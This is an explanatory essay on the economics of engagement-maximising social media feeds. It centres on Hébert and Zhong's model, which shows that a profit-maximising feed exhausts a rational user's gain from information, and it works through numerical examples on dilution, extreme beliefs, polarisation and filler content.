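# Engagement-maximising feeds and user welfare under limited attention

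## Feeds paid for by attention, and users who can process only so much

An engagement-maximising feed is a stream of posts, videos or other items that a platform selects and orders to hold each user's attention for as long as possible. The feed is free to users, but advertisers pay to place messages among the items, so the platform earns more when people watch more. Economists have built several models of what users gain from such feeds. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a platform that controls everything its user learns about some question. The user can process only a limited amount of information per minute and may leave at any moment. They find that the most profitable feed leaves a rational user no better off than if she had no information at all. Their result does not depend on weak self-control, which other economists use to explain heavy but unrewarding use.

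### How a feed earns money

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), or 97.6%. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) puts the share at 97% for early 2022, compared with 92% for Twitter and 81% for Google.

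Advertisers usually pay per click or per impression, meaning each time an ad is shown. Either way, ad revenue is the number of impressions times the average price per impression. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 14% more impressions than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price, which is consistent with its reported 27% growth in ad revenue (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28). To raise impressions, a platform can find more users, put more ads into each stretch of content, or keep each user for longer. Meta's daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user must have seen roughly a tenth more ads. Longer visits account for part of this increase. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits and video time on Facebook by 9%, and credited much of this growth to better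 recommendations.

Time per user is the quantity that the ordering of a feed affects most directly, and a platform can measure it on its own servers within hours of a change, which made it an obvious target. In a deposition that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" of earlier years, but said the company has focused on other metrics since some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). In a separate trial in Los Angeles, lawyers pointed to later internal "milestones" projecting that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyers' claims about these benchmarks. A projection is weaker evidence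 than an instruction to staff, so the documents don't establish how much time spent still influences the ordering of the feed.

Meta still tracks time spent. Li described time spent and reshares as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", which implies that longer visits are better. Hébert and Zhong give a reason to doubt this, since a user may also stay longer because the feed takes longer to show her what she came for.

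Time spent on a platform is only a proxy for its revenue, since an advertiser who pays per click owes nothing for a user who scrolls past every ad. In the economic models, *engagement* means the attention that earns the platform money. It coincides with time spent when the user processes as much as she can throughout her visit.

### The platform's dilemma

Suppose a user opens the feed to find out whether a heat pump would lower her heating bill. If the first video answers her question, she closes the app after five minutes, having seen two or three ads. If no video ever helps, she learns that the feed isn't useful and never opens it again. Hébert and Zhong begin from this dilemma. To earn the most, the feed must be useful enough for her to start watching, but it must inform her slowly enough that she keeps watching.

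Meta warns its shareholders of the second danger in its annual report for 2024. Unless people find its products useful, reliable and trustworthy, it says, the company may fail to maintain "the frequency and duration of their engagement". The dilemma leaves out frequency, or how often users return. A user who got her answer quickly may come back tomorrow with another question, so a platform that counts on her return has some reason to help her promptly. Hébert and Zhong's model does not include this incentive, because its user has one question and stops once.

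### Attention as a scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations that information consumes attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He illustrated this with his neighbours' new pair of rabbits, one male and one female. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the essay.

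Most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it. Simon urged friends to calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the value of the time they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, though they kept their subscriptions. By the same reasoning, people who use a free feed still give up valuable time. Simon also held that a good information system for managers should reduce the time they must spend receiving information, whereas a platform that sells its users' attention has an interest in increasing the time they spend on it.

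Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, later gave attention a unit, taken from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. His *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) treats a person as a communication channel, like a telephone line, that can carry only a finite amount of information. The person's actions can depend on events in the world only through the information that the channel carries. The theory that grew out of this proposal, *rational inattention*, assumes that people use their limited attention as well as they can.

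*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) surveys economic research on how people choose what to learn when their attention is limited. In one example, a manager must set a price without knowing the state of the market. She chooses what to find out and how precisely, receives a signal that is noisy because precision takes attention, and sets the best price given what she has learned. Many older models fixed in advance what kind of noisy information people receive. In this one, she can get any information she likes and is limited only by the attention needed to process it. She still makes mistakes, but she has some control over which ones. If errors lose the most money when demand is low, she can focus on detecting low demand. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why a shop may alternate between a regular price and a sale price when it could charge anything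 in between, why some investors hold undiversified portfolios, and why voters with little at stake give little attention to facts.

A feed doesn't change how much a user can process, but it lets the platform choose what she learns. Hébert and Zhong start from an earlier model in which one person decides both what to learn and when to stop, and they have the platform make the first decision instead.

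### Measuring what a user learns

A user's *belief* is the probability she gives to each possible answer. Her *prior* is her belief before she sees an item, and her *posterior* is her belief afterwards. Under *Bayesian updating*, she calculates her posterior odds of a yes by multiplying her prior odds by how many times more likely the item is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

In the heat pump example, the user has a prior of 50% and sees a video that points to the right answer 73.1% of the time. A favourable video is 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, times as likely if the heat pump would save her money as if it would not. It therefore moves her from even odds to 2.72 to 1, a posterior of 73.1%. An unfavourable video would lower her belief to 26.9%. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so her average posterior is 50%, the same as her prior. The average posterior equals the prior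 for every item and every starting belief, which limits what a platform can do. A Bayesian user who knows how the feed works may end up far from where she began, but she cannot expect in advance that it will push her in a particular direction.

*Entropy* is Shannon's measure of how uncertain a belief is. For a yes-or-no question, with probability q of yes, the formula is

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

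where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when the user is sure and reaches its maximum at 50%, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. *Mutual information* is the expected fall in entropy: the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors that the item might produce.

For the video, the posterior is either 73.1% or 26.9%, and both have the same entropy:

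0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 ≈ 0.582 nats.

The user has therefore received 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats. (The odd percentage is e/(1 + e), the point at which the user in Hébert and Zhong's first example would stop if she ran the feed herself.)

The *capacity limit*, which the formulas write as χ, is the most information she can process per unit of time. If it were 0.01 nats per minute, an invented figure, she would need at least eleven minutes on average to get from 50% to 73.1%. Higher certainty takes much longer:

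| Certainty reached, from 50% | Entropy left (nats) | Information received (nats) | Average minutes at 0.01 nats per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 73.1% | 0.582 | 0.111 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 37 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.637 | 64 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 69 |

The first ten percentage points take two minutes, while the nine from 90% to 99% take about 27 minutes. A platform that wants to fill time can therefore show only relevant material and make the user surer than she needs to be.

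How much a viewer learns from an item also depends on what she already believes. If she already puts the chance of a saving at 90%, the same video gives her only 0.041 nats of information on average. If it contradicts her, her estimate drops to 77% and she is less certain than before. Her uncertainty, measured by entropy, can rise after a particular item, but it cannot rise on average.

This measure leaves out much of what people ordinarily call attention. A clear chart and a muddled lecture count the same if they move the user's belief equally far. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that other cost functions can replace Shannon's, and Hébert and Zhong allow a family of them. Hébert and Zhong also leave open whether the user wants an answer to act on or simply wants to know, so their model covers curiosity about a celebrity's divorce as well as a question about heating. Enjoyment of watching fits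 less easily, because the model treats every minute before she stops as a loss to her.

### A user whose only defence is to leave

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different aims and cannot be fully controlled. For example, a lawyer may bill by the hour and also decide how many hours a case needs. The same problem arises with a feed, because the platform picks items on the user's behalf and earns money from the time she spends on it. The papers reverse the usual labels, calling the platform the *principal* because it designs the feed and the user the *agent* because she responds to the design. Hébert and Zhong apply the same mathematics to a teacher who wants a student engaged and a student who cares only about passing the test.

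A client can refuse to pay a slow lawyer, or agree a fixed fee at the start. The user of a free feed pays nothing, so she can't withhold payment or reward the platform for being brief. In Hébert and Zhong's model, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, her only response to a feed she dislikes is to stop using it. The platform would then have none of her attention to sell, so it must keep the feed worth at least as much to her as not using it. Economists call this condition the *participation constraint*.

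Hébert and Zhong assume a platform that knows the user's preferences perfectly and can shape all the information she receives. Real platforms know less, and their users can do a little more than leave. Instagram lets people tune their recommendations by writing prompts in ordinary language, and Facebook has a similar tool, for which Li reported early retention of over 80%. That percentage covers people who engage with the tool, so it is weak evidence about users at large.

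### Three standards of welfare

How well a feed treats its user depends on what it is compared with. One possible comparison is the feed she would run for herself. In this *user-optimal benchmark*, she chooses what information she sees and when she stops, under the same capacity limit. The *welfare gap* is how much worse off she is with the platform's feed than with this benchmark. The standard is demanding because such a feed may not be available to her, and someone would have to pay for it.

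A less demanding comparison is with having no feed at all. A third comparison uses the sum of the user's gain and the platform's profit, however it is divided between them.

These standards can lead to different judgements of the same feed. Suppose a feed that the user controls would be worth $3 to her, after counting her time, and would earn the platform 20 cents from ads. The platform's version keeps her longer, is worth $1 to her and earns 50 cents. It leaves her $2 short of her benchmark but $1 better off than with no feed, and the joint gain is $1.50 instead of $3.20. If the longer visit instead earned the platform $4 and was worth nothing to her, the joint gain would be $4, and the platform's feed would be better by the third standard than the one she would have chosen.

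A rational user can always decline to start, so the worst a feed can do on average is leave her no better off than she would be without it. A finding of actual harm requires a further assumption, such as weak self-control. The comparison also depends on what "without the feed" means. In Hébert and Zhong's model, it means deciding at once on the strength of the prior. But the woman with the heating bill could also ask a neighbour who owns a heat pump, and a feed that is only as good as knowing nothing would then be worse than her real alternative.

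## A worked example: how often to show relevant content, and how precise to make it

Hébert and Zhong illustrate the conflict between platform and user with an example small enough to check by hand. A user must choose between two options and initially has no idea which is right. A right choice is worth 1 to her and a wrong one −1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. Each unit of time on the feed reduces her payoff by 2. This delay cost is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere, minus any pleasure she takes in the feed. She can process at most 1 nat of information per unit of time.

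At the invented capacity of 0.01 nats per minute used earlier, one unit of time is 100 minutes. Making the right choice instead of the wrong one is then worth 100 minutes of her time. Those stakes are too low for buying a heat pump, but they would suit a choice between two films to watch tonight.

### Frequency against precision

Most of what the feed shows her is unrelated to the films. Relevant items arrive at random, at an average rate of α per unit of time, and each favours the better film with probability p. If film A is better, items favouring A arrive at rate αp and items favouring B at rate α(1 − p). If film B is better, the two rates swap. Arrivals follow a Poisson process, so the chance of a relevant item in the next minute is the same however long she has waited. The average wait is 1/α.

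A relevant item moves her from 50% to either p or 1 − p, so it gives her H(1/2) − H(p) nats. Her capacity therefore limits the platform to combinations that satisfy

α · (H(1/2) − H(p)) ≤ 1.

Once the limit on the user's attention binds, the platform can make relevant items more precise only by showing them less often. Hébert and Zhong read this as a choice between breadth and depth. A feed can skim many topics, so that something relevant to the user comes up soon but tells her little. Or it can cover a few topics in depth, but then the early items may all be irrelevant to her question. She can't take in many topics in depth in a short time.

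The limit applies to the expected amount of information she receives, taking into account the chance that nothing relevant arrives. If relevant items are rare enough, she may therefore learn in a moment from a single item what would take 40 minutes at a steady rate. The platform relies on this, and would do much worse if it had to inform her in many small steps.

The trade-off comes from earlier work on people who choose their own information. In *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, Zhong (2019) describes a firm deciding which new technology to adopt. It can run frequent tests that prove little, or tests that are hard to pass and so rarely bring good news. Because the firm discounts the future, it loses more from a delay when it expects more from its research, so it then prefers quicker, less precise tests. The film-goer loses the same amount with every minute, so her preferred balance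 does not shift.

### Three feeds compared

When the feed uses all of her capacity, the average wait equals the information in one relevant item. A user who acts on the first relevant item chooses correctly with probability p, and her expected payoff is

(2p − 1) − 2 · (H(1/2) − H(p)).

The first term is the value of a better choice and the second is the cost of waiting for it.

| Feed | Precision (p) | Arrival rate (α) | Expected wait | Wait in minutes, at 0.01 nats per minute | User's expected payoff |
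|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's choice | 0.731 | 9.01 | 0.111 | 11 | 0.240 |
| Intermediate feed | 0.916 | 2.47 | 0.404 | 40 | 0.023 |
| Platform's optimum | 0.924 | 2.36 | 0.424 | 42 | 0 |

Earlier versions of Hébert and Zhong's paper give the payoffs for the user's choice and the intermediate feed. For the platform's optimum, the authors give a formula with one unknown. The numbers in the last row are calculated by setting the user's payoff to zero and solving 2p − 1 = 2(H(1/2) − H(p)).

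If the feed showed a video every 30 seconds, about one video in 22 would be relevant under the user's choice, and about one in 85 under the platform's optimum.

The user chooses the precision p at which the value of one more percentage point equals the loss from the extra waiting. Another point is always worth 0.02 to her, while the loss is 0.02 × ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows as she becomes surer. The two are equal when the odds, p/(1 − p), equal e, so p = e/(1 + e), or 73.1%. At 92.4%, another point would still be worth 0.02, but she would lose 0.05 by waiting for it.

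The same answer follows from a general formula. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study people who give up payoff for information in proportion to the fall in entropy. When the options look alike beforehand, such a person picks each one with probability proportional to e^(payoff/λ), where λ is the payoff given up per nat. A nat takes the film-goer one unit of time, which is worth 2 to her, so λ = 2 and she picks the better film with probability e^(1/2)/(e^(1/2) + e^(−1/2)), which is again e/(1 + e).

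Matějka and McKay's formula describes a decision made in one step, but a feed runs over time. Hébert and Woodford (2023), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, show that a person who gathers evidence gradually, and stops when she likes, ends up with the same choice probabilities as in the one-step problem. The 0.240 is therefore the most she could get from any feed, however elaborate, under her capacity limit.

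In the intermediate feed, a relevant item moves her belief to odds four times as long as she would choose for herself. She waits 3.6 times as long and loses about 90% of her gain. The remaining gain of 0.023 is still positive, so she would rather watch than guess.

As the feed gets longer, her gain shrinks slowly at first, then much faster. A feed with 85% precision would hold her 2.4 times as long as the one she would choose, but still leave her two-thirds of her gain. The early loss is small because, near her preferred point, extra precision is worth almost as much to her as the wait it requires. A platform that wanted to keep its users fairly content could therefore get most of the extra time without taking most of their gain.

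A platform that cares only about engagement lengthens the feed until the user's gain from it is zero. If it went any further, she would not start. A feed that made her certain would take 0.693 units of time and cost her 1.386, for a choice worth at most 1. This result depends on the numbers in the example. If her delay cost were below about 1.44 per unit of time instead of 2, she would be willing to wait for certainty. The platform would then have no more information to give her, and she would keep some of the gain.

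The 2026 version of the paper gives the platform's precision as

p = e^(2/(2 − λ)) / (1 + e^(2/(2 − λ))),

where λ converts engagement into units of the user's payoff and takes whatever value brings her gain to zero. Here λ is about 1.20. With λ = 0 the formula gives the user's own choice, so the platform's feed is the one she would pick if her time cost her 0.80 per unit instead of 2. Hébert and Zhong show that for a user who starts at even odds, no other feed of any kind earns the platform as much.

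### Why she keeps waiting

Suppose the user has watched for half an hour and seen nothing about either film. Relevant items arrive at the same total rate whichever film is better, so she learns nothing from their absence and still gives each film a 50% chance of being the better one. Her expected wait for a relevant item is also the same as when she opened the app. She can't recover the lost half hour by leaving, so she faces the same decision as at the start, and if watching was worthwhile then, it still is.

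When no relevant item appears, the film-goer learns nothing and has no reason to reconsider, but only because items for and against each film are equally easy to find. Zhong's firm looks for confirmation that its favourite technology works, so every week without good news is mildly bad news. The firm gradually loses confidence and changes what it looks for.

She stops once a relevant item arrives. On the feed she prefers, one item makes her 73.1% sure of a film. A second item of the same quality could either make her surer of that film or bring her back to even odds. Neither result would give her a reason to switch, so a second item is not worth waiting for. At 92.4% she has even less reason to stay. The platform therefore gets one visit of random length from her, which it cannot extend once a relevant item has arrived.

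Waits vary widely around the average. In the platform's feed, about 31% of visits last longer than half a unit of time (50 minutes in the film example), compared with about 1% in the user's preferred feed. In these visits, her loss from waiting is greater than 1, which is more than even a right choice is worth. A user who looks back on a long visit may well correctly conclude that it was a waste of time, although continuing was never a mistake given what she knew.

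She doesn't mind the spread itself, because each extra minute is equally bad for her. Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, compares several ways of reaching a given level of knowledge: building up evidence and then deciding, waiting for one decisive item, and following a continuous stream of weak evidence. If every minute of delay is equally bad, these are all equally good for someone who controls her own learning. Someone who discounts the future prefers to wait for the single decisive item, because its arrival time varies most and so it has the best chance of coming early.

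At the platform's optimum, the user is indifferent between watching and guessing, and Hébert and Zhong assume that she watches. This assumption matters little, because lowering the precision from 92.4% to 92% would leave her 0.011 better off watching than guessing and reduce her time on the platform by about 2%.

### A user who already leans one way

The platform can hold a user longest when she has no idea which film to choose. Suppose a friend's recommendation has already made her 60% sure that film A is the right choice. Choosing A immediately is now worth 0.2 to her, so staying on the feed has to be worth more than 0.2, instead of more than 0.

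Her own preferred feed would still take her to 73.1% for one film or the other. Hébert and Zhong point out that the stopping beliefs under the user's preferred feed stay the same over a range of starting beliefs, while those under the platform's feed change. Solving the platform's problem again for a user who starts at 60% gives a stopping belief of about 85%, compared with 92.4% for the undecided user. The average wait falls from 0.424 to 0.250, and the welfare gap from 0.240 to 0.080. At a starting belief of 73.1%, the wait falls to zero, because even her own preferred feed would no longer be worth her time.

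This gives the platform a reason to prefer questions on which its users are undecided. The welfare gap in the example is also largest at even odds, where it is 0.240, because the user then has the most to gain from information and so the most to lose to the platform.

### Whether user and platform lose together

The platform's optimal feed keeps the undecided user 3.8 times as long as the feed she would choose, an extra 0.313 units of time. The extra time lowers her welfare by 0.626, and the better choice of film raises it by 0.386. In the film example, she spends 31 more minutes for information worth about 19 minutes of her time, so the welfare gap is 12 minutes.

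The platform earns money during those 31 minutes, and the two parties lose together only if its extra revenue is smaller than her loss. Let r be what the platform earns per unit of time, in the same units as her payoff. Moving from her choice to the platform's optimum changes their joint gain by

0.313r − 0.240,

which is positive only if r is more than about 0.77. The platform must therefore earn at least 38% of what the time costs her. This leaves out advertisers, who may gain or lose as well.

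In money terms, the threshold looks high for a busy user. Suppose an hour on the feed costs her $12, net of enjoyment. The longer visit then wastes value overall unless the platform earns more than $4.61 from each extra hour. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand impressions, that is about 460 ads an hour, or one every eight seconds. If she instead likes the feed nearly as much as the alternatives, so that an hour costs her only $1, and her stakes in the choice are smaller in proportion, about 38 ads an hour would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how much users would rather be doing something else, which is an assumption that the example does not explain.

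When the platform's revenue per minute, r, is above 0.77, the user and the platform are jointly better off with the platform's optimum than with the user's choice, but a feed between the two may be better still. Their joint loss from each minute is her delay cost minus r, so their best feed is the one she would choose if her delay cost were 2 − r. With r = 0.5, that feed's precision is 79%. Their best feed matches the platform's optimum only when r is about 1.20, the value of λ. If r were higher, they would jointly gain from an even longer visit, but she would refuse it because all of the extra gain would go to the platform.

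The loss arises because the user can give the platform only her attention. Hébert and Zhong note that if the platform could charge money for a feed it had committed to, it would offer the one she likes best, since she would pay most for it. She would pay up to 0.240, equivalent to 12 minutes of her time. Their argument applies to a platform whose only revenue is fees. One that also sold ads would choose the feed that is best for itself and the user combined. Even if it offered the user's favourite feed with ads and charged 0.240, it would earn more than from the free feed whenever r is below 0.77.

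A fee that high would again leave her no better off than guessing. Charging money would remove the wasted time, but the platform would keep the saving unless something such as a rival service held the price down. Hébert and Zhong also observe that publishers who charge, such as the *New York Times*, generally have far fewer users than free platforms. Their model assumes the feed is free and does not explain why platforms choose not to charge.

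## The general model: why the user gains nothing, and what the platform shows

The film-goer, who gains nothing from the platform's feed, is a special case. She has only two options and starts at even odds, and Shannon's entropy measures how much she learns. Hébert and Zhong prove the same result for any finite number of possible answers, any starting belief and many other measures of information. Their general model also covers platforms that earn money from only some kinds of attention. The user gains nothing from any of these platforms, but they differ in what they show her.

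### The user's belief and the platform's choice

The user's question has a finite number of possible answers, and the true one doesn't change during her visit. Her belief, q, is a list of probabilities, one for each answer. It starts at her prior, q₀, and is q_τ when she stops at time τ. The model assigns three quantities to every belief she could hold.

| Function | Meaning | In the film example |
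|---|---|---|
| û(q) | The user's expected payoff if she stops and makes the best choice she can | The larger of 2q − 1 and 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that film A is better |
| H(q) | How much information processing it takes to reach the belief | Minus Shannon's entropy |
| G(q) | How much the platform earns by bringing her to the belief | The same as H |

In the earlier sections, H stood for entropy, which falls on average as the user learns. Hébert and Zhong's H has the opposite sign, so from here on it rises on average as she learns.

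All three functions are convex, so when information may move the user's belief to any of several new ones, each function's average over those new beliefs is at least as high as its value at her current belief. For û, this means that information never makes her choices worse on average. Hébert and Zhong assume a stronger form of convexity for H, so that learning anything takes up some capacity. G may be flat in some directions, because the platform may earn nothing when she learns certain things.

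Over a visit, the user's belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected future value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The rule that her average posterior equals her prior therefore holds at every moment of the visit. Under this constraint, the platform can make her belief change gradually, swing back and forth, or stay constant for an hour and then jump.

Her capacity sets the other limit. Over any period of length δ, H can rise by at most χδ on average, whatever she has already seen. Within these two limits, the platform may choose any feed. It wants to maximise expected engagement, E[G(q_τ) − G(q₀)], where E is the average over all possible outcomes. It knows that she will choose when to stop so as to maximise E[û(q_τ) − κτ].

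### Two inequalities that hold for every feed

In Lemma 1, Hébert and Zhong set out two inequalities that every feed must satisfy, so they do not need to search through these feeds one by one.

One comes from the user's freedom to leave. She could have closed the app at once and received û(q₀), so if she watches, the improvement in her choice must on average be worth at least the time it costs her:

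E[û(q_τ) − û(q₀)] ≥ κE[τ].

The other comes from her capacity. She can't learn more in a visit than she can process in that time:

E[H(q_τ) − H(q₀)] ≤ χE[τ].

The value of what she learns therefore puts a ceiling on the average length of her visit, and the amount of information puts a floor under it. No feed is possible if the floor is above the ceiling, so

(κ/χ)E[H(q_τ) − H(q₀)] ≤ E[û(q_τ) − û(q₀)].

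The information must be worth at least as much to the user as the time she spends processing it. A feed that made the film-goer 95% sure would break this rule, because it would take 0.49 units of time, worth 0.99 to her, and the better choice would be worth only 0.90.

The combined inequality no longer depends on the length of the visit or the order in which items appear. It depends only on the beliefs at which the user might stop and the probability of each. The platform's problem is now to choose one probability distribution over these beliefs instead of a whole history of content.

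### Why the user keeps none of the gain

At the platform's optimum, the combined inequality holds with equality. Suppose instead that the user still gained something from the platform's best distribution of final beliefs. The platform could then change the feed to give her a small probability of reaching the beliefs that would earn it the most money, such as complete certainty. Hébert and Zhong assume that she would refuse to wait for these beliefs if the feed offered nothing else. But a small enough chance of them would reduce her gain without eliminating it, so she would still watch. The platform would earn more, so the original distribution couldn't have been the best one.

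This argument, which is part of Proposition 1, assumes that the platform always wants more engagement than the user will give. This is true for the film-goer, because becoming certain would take more attention than it is worth to her. The argument does not depend on the number of answers, the user's starting belief or the exact shape of H.

The platform aims to maximise the user's attention, not to lower her welfare. But as long as she still gains from using it, the platform could trade some of that gain for more of her time.

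Proposition 1 also describes the distribution that the platform chooses. It maximises

E[û(q) − (κ/χ)H(q) + λG(q)].

The three terms are the value of the user's choice, her loss from the time she needs to process the information, and the platform's earnings, which λ converts into units of her payoff, as in the film example. Economists who study rational inattention already know how to solve one-step problems of this form.

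When there are two answers, the solution can be found by plotting the expression in the brackets against the user's belief. Setting λ = 0 gives the user's own choice. For the film-goer, the curve is at 1.386 at even odds, rises to peaks of 1.627 at 26.9% and 73.1%, and falls to 1 when she is certain. A straight line across the two peaks touches the curve at the beliefs where she would stop. At even odds, the line is 0.240 above the curve, which is her gain from learning. Adding λG moves the peaks outwards to 7.6% and 92.4%.

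### Dilution, a feed that reaches the limit

The combined inequality limits what a platform can earn, but some feed must actually reach that limit, and the user must not want to leave it halfway through. *Dilution* solves both problems. The user learns nothing until a relevant item arrives at a random moment, and this item takes her straight to one of the final beliefs in the platform's chosen distribution. Relevant items arrive at the rate

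α = χ / E[H(q) − H(q₀)],

which is her capacity divided by the average amount of information in one item.

Proposition 2 confirms that this feed works. In a short period δ, an item arrives with probability at most αδ, so the user receives at most χδ of information on average, which is within her capacity. Until an item arrives, she faces the same decision as at the start, just as the film-goer did, so she has no reason to leave early.

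Theorem 1 combines these steps. The diluted feed earns the platform as much as any feed could, and the user's expected payoff from it is

E[û(q_τ) − κτ] = û(q₀),

exactly what she would get by deciding at once. The welfare gap is then as large as it can be for a user who is free to leave: she loses everything she would have gained from a feed of her own. Here the platform can bind itself in advance to what it will show and can move her belief in a single jump.

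Other feeds may earn the platform just as much. For example, if the film-goer already leans towards one film, the platform can sometimes bring her back towards even odds before the decisive item arrives. Her expected gain at the start is zero under every optimal feed.

"Gain" here is measured by û, and the proof assumes very little about û beyond convexity. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hébert and Zhong point out that û may even reflect mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is. In that case, the user expects to break even but may not. Suppose the film-goer overestimates by a factor of two how much the choice of film matters. She still waits 0.424 units of time on average, at a cost of 0.848, but the better choice is really worth only 0.424. She would have been better off without the feed, although she behaved sensibly given her beliefs.

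### Final beliefs are more extreme

By the results of Hébert and Woodford, the user's final beliefs in the user-optimal benchmark maximise

E[û(q) − (κ/χ)H(q)],

which is the platform's problem without the term λG. When all learning earns the platform money equally (G = H), the platform's expression becomes û − (κ/χ − λ)H. As in the film example, it therefore chooses the feed that a user with cheaper time would want.

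For other forms of G, the platform's feed need not match what any such user would want. Hébert and Zhong still prove, in Proposition 3, that every final belief under the platform's feed lies outside the *convex hull* of the user's preferred final beliefs. With two answers, the convex hull is the range between the lowest and highest of those beliefs, and with three it can be a triangle.

Suppose the film-goer has a third film to choose from, with all three equally likely to be the best and the payoffs unchanged. On her own feed, she would stop after an average of 12 minutes, when she was 57.6% sure of one film and gave each of the others 21.2%. This belief and the corresponding beliefs for the other two films are the corners of the triangle. The platform would keep her for 47 minutes, until she was 80.6% sure of one film and gave each of the others 9.7%. That belief is outside the triangle.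 Her gain over guessing is 0.239 on her own feed and zero on the platform's.

The proof separately rules out beliefs inside the hull and beliefs at its corners. If the feed left the user at a belief inside the hull, the platform could show her more, moving her to the beliefs she would have chosen herself. She would gain, and the platform would earn at least as much. It could then use her gain to get more engagement.

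At one of the user's own preferred beliefs, a little more information is worth almost exactly as much to her as the extra time it takes. The platform can therefore give her slightly more at almost no loss to her, while its earnings grow in proportion to the extra information. It will always do so unless those earnings drop off at precisely that belief, which Hébert and Zhong rule out by assuming that G is smooth. The result also requires that the user, choosing for herself, would want some information but stop short of certainty, because a belief that is already certain cannot become more extreme.

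### More extreme does not mean less accurate

Hébert and Zhong draw what they call a loose connection between this result and complaints that recommendation algorithms lead people down "rabbit holes". In their model, a user who goes down one receives more depth on fewer topics than she would like. The phrase often suggests that someone ends up with false beliefs, but their model does not predict this, because the user knows how the feed works and draws the correct conclusion from every item. Of the users who end up 92.4% sure of a film, 92.4% are right, whereas only 73.1% would be right on the feed they would have chosen.

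The platform's feed makes film-goers less likely to pick the worse film, but it makes the mistake harder to correct when it happens. On that feed, 7.6% pick the worse film with great confidence, whereas 26.9% would pick it on their own feed but be much less sure of their choice.

The 2025 version also applies the result to polarisation. Suppose two undecided film-goers watch separately and receive independent evidence. On the feeds they would choose, they end up favouring different films 39% of the time, and their beliefs are then 46 percentage points apart. On the platform's feeds, they disagree only 14% of the time, but their beliefs are then 85 points apart. Across all such pairs, the platform's feeds reduce the average distance between beliefs from 18 points to 12. The model therefore predicts more polarisation if the term means a wide gap between those who disagree, but this example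 predicts less if it means the average distance between two users.

If a platform showed users only items they already agreed with, or promoted false stories because people click on them, the users in this model would recognise the selection and discount what they saw. Such feeds could produce much worse beliefs, but to explain false beliefs this way, a theory needs users who do not fully understand how the platform selects content, or who take its items at face value.

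### What earns the platform money

G represents how the platform turns attention into revenue. Hébert and Zhong study two opposite cases. In one, all the user's learning is equally profitable. In the other, the platform earns money only when she learns about something irrelevant to her choice.

Suppose there are two unrelated questions: which film is better, and which of two phones has the better camera. The film-goer cares only about the film. Each question starts at even odds, and Shannon's measure applies to both. Information about the phones is *filler*, which takes up her capacity but doesn't help her.

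When advertisers pay per impression, without checking whether anyone looked, the platform earns money from the user's attention to either topic, so G = H. By Proposition 4, it nevertheless shows her only films. A nat about films takes as long to process as a nat about phones and brings in the same revenue, but it also helps her choose, which makes her willing to stay longer. The platform uses that extra time to give her more precise information about films. Hébert and Zhong describe the resulting feed as narrow but deep.

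The argument requires that the relevant material can be made more precise, a condition the proposition does not state. If the film-goer's delay cost were 1 instead of 2, she could learn for certain which film was better in 0.693 units of time. This would cost her 0.693 for a choice worth 1, leaving her a gain of 0.307. The platform would have nothing more to teach her about films, but it could take the remaining gain by adding 0.307 nats about phones, which would extend her visit from 0.693 to 1. A user with a low delay cost therefore keeps some of her gain only if the platform has no filler to add.

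### When only filler pays

Some advertisers pay per click, or track whether their ads work. The platform then earns money only if the user attends to the ad, which may be unrelated to her question. Hébert and Zhong represent this by letting G depend only on what she learns about phones.

Proposition 5 shows that this platform gives her exactly the film information she would have chosen for herself, mixed with as much filler as she will tolerate. The platform shows film information only to make the visit worthwhile for her, and the information she would choose herself gives her the largest gain, so it lets the platform add the most filler. With Shannon's measure and two independent questions, the total information is the sum of the information about each, so the filler doesn't change how precise the film information should be.

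With the same numbers as before, the film-goer's preferred film information takes 0.111 units of time and leaves her a gain of 0.240. Each unit of time spent on filler reduces her gain by 2, so the platform can add 0.120 units of filler before her gain reaches zero. She then waits 0.231 units on average, or about 23 minutes in the film example, of which 12 are filler. The filler would make her 74% sure which phone has the better camera, so she learns slightly more about phones than about films.

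In a diluted feed, the platform could fill these 12 minutes by showing her, instead of phone videos, a single review that compares the films and includes a sponsored passage about a phone. This review would carry more than twice as much information as the film comparison alone, so it would arrive less than half as often, and she would wait through more irrelevant posts before seeing it.

The user can't recover the lost time by ignoring the phone passage. Hébert and Zhong explain in the 2025 version that the platform decides when relevant items arrive, so skipping the filler doesn't bring the next one sooner. She is equally well off whether or not she takes in the filler, and they assume she takes it in. They have in mind clickbait and "stealth marketing" that users can't tell apart from useful content.

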